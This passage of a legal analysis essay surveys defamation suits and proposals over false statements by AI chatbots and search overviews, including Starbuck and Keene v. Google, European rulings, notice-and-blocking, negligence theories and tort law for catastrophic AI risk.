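His warnings to Google are much better evidence. In December 2023 he complained on X about Bard's statements, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google argued that these complaints concerned an older product and different falsehoods. Judge Adams kept them in the case because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a design, but did not call them strong evidence.

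Starbuck also sent Google letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and its legal department received both. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. But neither side gave the letters to the court, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they identified. Their contents could decide the case. If Starbuck told Google that its AI was falsely accusing him of sexual assault, and the responsible employees let it continue, he would have evidence that they knew about a particular statement. If he complained only in general terms, Google may have known little more about the specific outputs than OpenAI did in *Walters*.

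Google argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to whoever was responsible for the AI's output. Adams agreed that Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice by responsible individuals, but would not assume that this excluded the legal department, since managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". Discovery will have to establish who read the letters, whom they told, and whether any of those people could have stopped the statements. Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring a complaint to explain this, but Starbuck will probably need an answer by trial, because it is hard to call Google's failure to act reckless if it could have done nothing.

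### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case concerns ordinary Google searches. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir about this became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

According to Keene, Google's AI Overviews stated in May and June 2025 that he was serving life without parole, in one version "for the murders of three women". Two of the searches that produced these statements were for his net worth and whether he was still alive. The AI may have confused him with Hall. Each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. Keene says that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the Overviews, and that Google apologized each of the three times he complained.

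On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss most of the case. Google had argued that its Overviews carry a warning that they "may include mistakes". In passages of the ruling published by Reason, Durkin declined to consider the warning because Keene disputed that it had appeared. Keene's lawyer said his test searches had shown no warning.

Google also argued that readers could easily check the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin answered that a link to a correct source does not by itself cure a defamatory statement. He reasoned that citations make an Overview look like a summary of verified facts, so many readers will see no need to click on them. This seems right, and it could hurt developers well beyond search, because chatbots now often attach links to their answers, and a link can make a false answer more convincing without correcting it.

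Durkin also explained why *Walters* did not help Google. The journalist in that case chose to use a chatbot and saw its warnings, whereas someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants a fact and has not asked an AI to write anything. Google says that search is meant to connect people to "relevant and reliable information". A company that advertises reliability will struggle to persuade a court that no reasonable user would rely on its product.

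The claims over the life sentence survived, but the claim over a statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking" did not. That is unsurprising given his guilty plea, although the conviction was later expunged. As in Delaware, the judge assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true. Neither court found that Google was liable or that it had acted with actual malice.

Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the new complaint adds Overviews from June to September 2026 and accuses Google of failing to correct its errors over seventeen months. The strongest addition is an Overview of June 15, which allegedly repeated, about a year after he had complained, that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. As a limited public figure, Keene must prove actual malice, and a falsehood repeated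 after notice is the sort of evidence that Walters lacked.

It is less clear whether the other new statements help Keene. One called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and another a "successful drug/gun dealer". Keene denies selling guns or being a kingpin, but Google can respond that he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and that "kingpin" is a loose description. The complaint's first page seeks at least $2.5 million, but a later request for general damages reads "$250.000.000", apparently meaning $250 million. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny described it on October 15.

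### Germany and Canada

A court in Munich has gone further than any of the US courts, granting two publishers, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, a preliminary injunction against Google in 2026. When users searched for either company's name with the word "scam", which autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview said the company was "known for dubious business practices" and described subscription traps. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the Overviews, according to ASIS International (2026).

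Google argued that the Overview's content was not its own. The court disagreed because an Overview does more than list links, and this one contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. The publishers could sue a website over what it had written, but only Google could correct a statement that appeared only in its Overview. The same reasoning would count against a Section 230 defense in the United States.

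Such an injunction is easier to obtain than damages in an American suit. German law allows a court to forbid the repetition of an unlawful statement without proof that the defendant was at fault, so the publishers did not have to show what anyone at Google knew. US courts rarely issue preliminary injunctions against speech. The Munich order is also provisional. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google plans to appeal and says the case involves narrow, specific errors. It also reports that the court refused to limit the order to Germany.

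In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of a campaign group. Some coverage still treated the later Munich ruling as the first to hold an AI company responsible for its system's speech. The Munich ruling does appear to be the first to hold Google directly responsible for an AI Overview.

In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly described him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia canceled his concert in December 2025 because of the false description. Canadian libel law generally presumes that a defamatory statement is false and does not require the plaintiff to prove fault, so he may not need the evidence about Google's employees that Starbuck and Keene are still looking for.

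## Whether defamation liability can hold AI companies to account

In the United States, defamation suits have so far affected AI companies only through settlements, legal bills and publicity. In principle, a lawsuit can also make a company pay for the harm it caused. If the company expects to pay often enough, taking precautions becomes cheaper than facing lawsuits. Discovery can also force the company to hand over records of what employees knew and which fixes they considered.

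Compensation helps only the people who sue, and a company can avoid discovery by settling early, as Meta did with Starbuck. Most of the case for defamation liability therefore rests on deterrence, the idea that the threat of lawsuits changes how companies build their products.

### A hypothetical example

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a chatbot generates 10,000 damaging false statements about private individuals in a year, each causing $5,000 of harm on average, or $50 million in total. One victim in 20 finds out. One in 50 of those sues, and one in five of those who sue wins $250,000, more than the average harm because the worst-hurt victims are likeliest to sue. The expected awards are:

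10,000 × 5% × 2% × 20% × $250,000 = $500,000

That is 1% of the harm. Defending the ten suits at $300,000 each costs another $3 million. Suppose a precaution costing $10 million a year would prevent 80% of the false statements. It would avert $40 million of harm but save the company only $2.8 million, so a company that looked only at its legal costs would not pay for it. The table shows what happens if more victims find out, or if more of their suits succeed.

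| Hypothetical year | Starting case | 20% of victims find out | 60% of suits succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who find out | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Lawsuits | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Successful lawsuits | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Awards | $0.5 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Defense costs | $3 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| Company's total cost | $3.5 million | $14 million | $4.5 million |
| Saved by the $10 million precaution | $2.8 million | $11.2 million | $3.6 million |

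The precaution saves the company more than it costs only when more victims find out about the false statements. Tripling the plaintiffs' success rate makes little difference here, although in practice better odds would attract more lawsuits. The privacy of chatbot conversations may therefore weaken deterrence more than any rule about fault does. False statements in AI Overviews are easier to police because many people see them and some tell the victim, as Wolf River's customers did.

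Most of the company's cost in the example comes from defending suits, which it has to do even if it was careful. It can reduce that cost by making its chatbot's answers more accurate, but also by making the chatbot refuse to discuss people. The example leaves out bad publicity and the chance of one enormous award, either of which could lead a company to take the precaution anyway.

### Liability after notice

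In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh tentatively argues that a company could be liable, even to a public figure, if it is notified of a particular falsehood and refuses to act. In practice, companies would need a system he calls "notice-and-blocking". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes how it might work. A victim shows the company that, for example, a quotation about them appears in none of the publications the chatbot cited. The company adds the false assertion to a table and checks the model's output against the table before showing it to the user. This doesn't require retraining the model. If the company does nothing and the chatbot repeats the assertion, the company is acting knowingly or recklessly.

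Volokh compares an AI company to a bookstore, which did not write its books but can be liable for selling one after learning that it is libelous. He would not require a company to investigate every dispute. If a chatbot accurately reports a credible source and the person it describes says the source is wrong, the company could leave the answer unchanged.

This proposal deals well with the objection that a chatbot has no state of mind, because a person at the company reads the complaint. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, likewise think that a company may be liable if it knows its software regularly generates a particular false statement and does nothing. But notice can't help victims who never learn of the statement, and they make up 95% of the victims in the starting case.

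Filters are also imprecise. A rephrased accusation may get past a filter, while a broader filter may block true statements about the same person. Volokh accepts both problems and asks only for reasonable steps. Henderson and colleagues add that people will abuse the system to remove accurate information about themselves, as some have abused copyright takedowns. Companies will probably grant too many complaints, since refusing one risks a lawsuit and granting one risks nothing.

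Blocking a person's name can stop a chatbot from repeating false statements about them, but it also blocks true statements about them and about everyone else with that name. In 2023 the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had been imprisoned for bribery. Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had resolved the matter by agreeing to filter the false statements, and that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. Other names had the same effect, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, but the link to a defamation claim is only an inference in those cases.

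In October 2025 Senator Blackburn wrote to Google that its Gemma model had invented a rape allegation against her, which she called defamation. She had not sued, but within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for developers. Google kept the model available to developers by other means and said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Starbuck had sued Google about a week before the letter. His suit may have made Google more cautious, but there is no public evidence that it did.

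### Liability for careless design

Liability for negligent design could cover false statements that nobody has complained about. Volokh borrows the test from product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods, where a plaintiff can point to a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he suggests that a chatbot could check that quotations exist, stop using quotation marks, or automatically recheck any answer that accuses someone of misconduct. When he asked ChatGPT for more detail about a plagiarism allegation it had just made against a law professor, it withdrew the allegation, so an automatic recheck might have caught the error before he saw it.

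Volokh also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page document on GPT-4, which covered risks such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. A plaintiff could use such an omission as evidence of carelessness. Some developers now test for defamation. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes a test called "private person defamation", in which testers tried to make the model invent a lawsuit or a damaging biography. The model almost always rejected the nonexistent lawsuit, except in the one tested language with little training text. It also usually refused to generate biographies. The developers tried only a few scenarios, so the results do not show how often ordinary users would see a false accusation. But the test makes it harder for a larger company to argue that such testing is impractical.

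Differences between models might also help a plaintiff. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* testified that all major language models hallucinate. A plaintiff today could respond by showing that some guess far more than others. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions they cannot answer correctly, and its results in October and November 2026 differed widely between leading models.

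Such differences alone would not prove negligence. The test does not measure claims about people, and a model that guesses less may be worse at something else users value. An expert would have to show that a particular precaution explains the differences and that the defendant could have adopted it.

A plaintiff might still overcome the defense that everyone in the industry has the same problem. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future* that courts have long treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Georgia's rule in *Walters* is less helpful to plaintiffs because it measures a publisher by the care normal in its profession.

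Dickinson thinks existing defamation law is enough, because it already covers both defective design and continued publication after notice. The law has never required a human author who meant the words. In 1983 a Georgia appeals court allowed a libel claim over a phone book that misprinted an auto repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The case is a good answer to the claim that software cannot commit libel. But everyone in town could read the phone book, and Dickinson's argument does little for people defamed in private chats.

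Henderson and colleagues worry that a company may avoid finding out what its model generates, because knowledge could make it liable. Correcting the model through human feedback could also make the company liable, by showing that it knew what the model was likely to generate. They would therefore change the law to drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI output and make a company liable only if it had not used standard practices to reduce false statements. A company that followed agreed best practices would be protected from liability by a safe harbor.

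For private plaintiffs this seems workable now, since *Gertz* requires only some fault and careless design is a kind of fault. For public figures, courts would first have to decide that *Sullivan* does not apply to AI output. Large developers would also have the most influence over what counts as best practice under the safe harbor, the same weakness Goldman saw in using industry standards to judge OpenAI.

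In *Bots Behaving Badly*, Brown proposes applying product liability to defamation by chatbots. Courts would then examine the product's design rather than what anyone at the company believed. But Henderson and colleagues point out that courts have not applied product liability to pure speech. It is also unclear whether suing under product liability would avoid the First Amendment limits on defamation claims. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court required a public figure to prove actual malice even though he was suing for emotional distress, not libel. Brown's approach therefore looks more promising for private plaintiffs than for public figures.

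Two newer proposals would make cases easier to prove. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article on AI liability generally, Ramakrishnan suggests a "malfunction doctrine" that would let a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way take a negligence claim to a jury without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts because so many have financial or social ties to AI companies. Under such a rule, Walters's lack of an expert would have mattered less, though he would still have lost for lack of damages.

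In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose requiring developers to warn users about hallucinations and to keep search records for a limited time, so that victims can prove who saw a false statement. In return, the law would treat developers as distributors, like Volokh's bookstore. The warnings would probably add little, since chatbots already carry them. The records could be very useful to someone like Starbuck, who has to find people who actually saw the false statements. But they wouldn't alert victims who don't know about the statements, and other users may object to the company keeping their chats for a stranger's lawsuit.

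### Over-blocking, free speech and cost

Volokh himself makes a strong case against negligence liability in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. A reporter can check one story about one private person with extra care, but a chatbot's developer has to set rules for millions of answers in advance. A chatbot may also be unable to tell reliably whether someone is a public figure, so precautions meant to protect private individuals could make its answers about politicians vaguer too. Henderson and colleagues fear models that produce only positive statements about people, or none, and so conceal true information about, for example, a sexual predator.

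In a 2026 draft about medical advice, Gringras uses the term "defensive AI" for a similar practice, in which companies train models to disclose less because they expect this to reduce errors and lawsuits. He argues that they may instead become liable for leaving out a warning about a life-threatening condition. Defamation law does not create a similar risk for companies whose models withhold warnings. The victim of a false accusation can sue, but a user who never receives a true warning about a contractor will rarely know it and would usually have no claim.

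The free speech argument depends on whose speech a chatbot's output is. Volokh thinks the First Amendment should protect this output as fully as it protects the *New York Times*, mainly because users have an interest in receiving information. Defamation claims would still be possible, within the limits of *Sullivan* and *Gertz*. Salib (2024) argues that AI output is not protected speech at all, because neither the developer nor the user communicates anything through it. If Salib is right, a state might be free to impose liability without fault. Henderson and colleagues see some merit in this kind of argument but doubt that courts will accept it.

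Litigation is expensive for careful companies as well as careless ones. Fuller (2026) observes in *Defamation by AI* that disputes about actual malice and negligence often require expensive discovery, so even a successful defense can be a burden. OpenAI and Google can afford that, but a new competitor may not be able to. Volokh doesn't regard this as decisive, since makers of cars and drugs face the same problem. But he acknowledges the argument that AI should be treated differently because a damaged reputation is less serious than a car crash.

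Volokh also warned that AI companies might be unable to buy liability insurance. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. The exclusions concern AI risks generally, so a link to defamation is an inference. They could improve or reduce safety, because a company without insurance has more reason to be careful but no insurer checking its precautions. A small company without insurance may also be unable to pay a victim.

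### Data protection and product liability bills

European data protection law avoids several of these obstacles. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it invented a story that he had murdered his children (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, relying on the rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that personal data must be accurate.

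Unlike a US defamation claim, a complaint to a regulator about accuracy doesn't require proof that anyone else read the statement, that it led to lost income, or what anyone at OpenAI believed. The regulator can investigate at its own expense, order changes and impose large fines. But the regulator may take years, and Holmen would have to go to court separately for compensation. The regulator also has to decide what accuracy means for a model that generates a new answer each time. Sweden's authority already regards the accuracy rule as a practical tool against hallucinations, according to *Beyond Accuracy*.

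Other European rules govern the company's procedures. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that false statements about individuals count as a risk to fundamental rights under the EU's Digital Services Act, and that a code of practice under the AI Act lists hallucinations among the risks developers must evaluate. These rules could expose a problem before anyone sues, but they do not compensate individual victims.

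American legislators have focused mostly on physical and psychological harm, especially suicides linked to chatbots. Ramakrishnan lists the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers under product liability principles, and a California statute that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The California law would stop a developer from blaming the chatbot for a libel, but the plaintiff would still have to prove fault. A federal product liability law might help private plaintiffs if it covers damage to reputation, but Congress cannot remove the actual malice rule by statute because the Supreme Court based it on the Constitution.

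### What carries over to severe AI harms

Victims of a severe AI harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or the release of a biological weapon, must first show that they were owed a legal duty of care. This is in one respect easier than in defamation, because ordinary negligence law covers foreseeable physical injury without special rules about reputation. It covers purely financial or emotional harm much less readily. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under existing doctrine, the developer might not be liable to the customer even if it was negligent.

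A duty is also harder to establish when AI causes physical harm by giving someone bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to readers who relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* analyzes AI errors in terms of duty. Henderson and colleagues summarize her explanation of such cases as either that there is no general duty to publish accurate information to strangers, or that the link between the words and the injury is too remote. Defamation law is unusual in protecting a stranger from false words, so a victory for Starbuck or Keene would not establish that a chatbot's developer owes the same duty to a user who follows dangerous advice.

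Notice also matters in negligence claims over catastrophes, but in a modified form. A public figure suing for defamation must show what the developer knew about a particular statement, whereas negligence law requires only that the developer could have foreseen the type of harm. Failed safety tests, employee warnings and smaller incidents could be evidence that it was foreseeable. But a person defamed by a chatbot can complain and wait to see whether it repeats the statement, while a catastrophe may leave no second chance to prevent the harm.

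The standard of care is the part of defamation law that applies most directly to other AI harms. Whether the harm is a false accusation or a cyberattack, the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. The plaintiff in *Walters* lost partly because he had no evidence of one. But precautions against one harm may not prevent the other. A filter on Brian Hood's name stops one false accusation without making the model more truthful or safer.

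The largest difference between defamation and catastrophic harm is size. Defamation suits deter too little partly because many victims suffer small, hidden harms. Everyone would notice a catastrophe, but no company could pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a developer's conduct caused $1 million of damage and carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, and a simple version of Weil's method would add that to the award. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), his framework also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

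Defamation cases would be a poor place to start awarding such damages, because *Gertz* restricts punitive damages and a false accusation is usually weak evidence of the chance of a disaster. Weil himself would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. He acknowledges that without this limit, companies might eliminate the small incidents that serve as warnings and leave the catastrophic risk almost unchanged.

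Scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) responds to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article adds two reasons for doubt. A developer facing a claim larger than its assets has little to lose, and may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Any liability can also discourage a company from investigating dangers that its own employees understand best.

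The second problem already exists in defamation, where evidence that a company knew about a false statement helps the plaintiff. It is much worse when society depends on AI companies to discover how their systems could cause mass harm. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms or to hire independent evaluators. He also wants regulation that checks precautions before anyone is hurt, which seems necessary for any harm too large to compensate.
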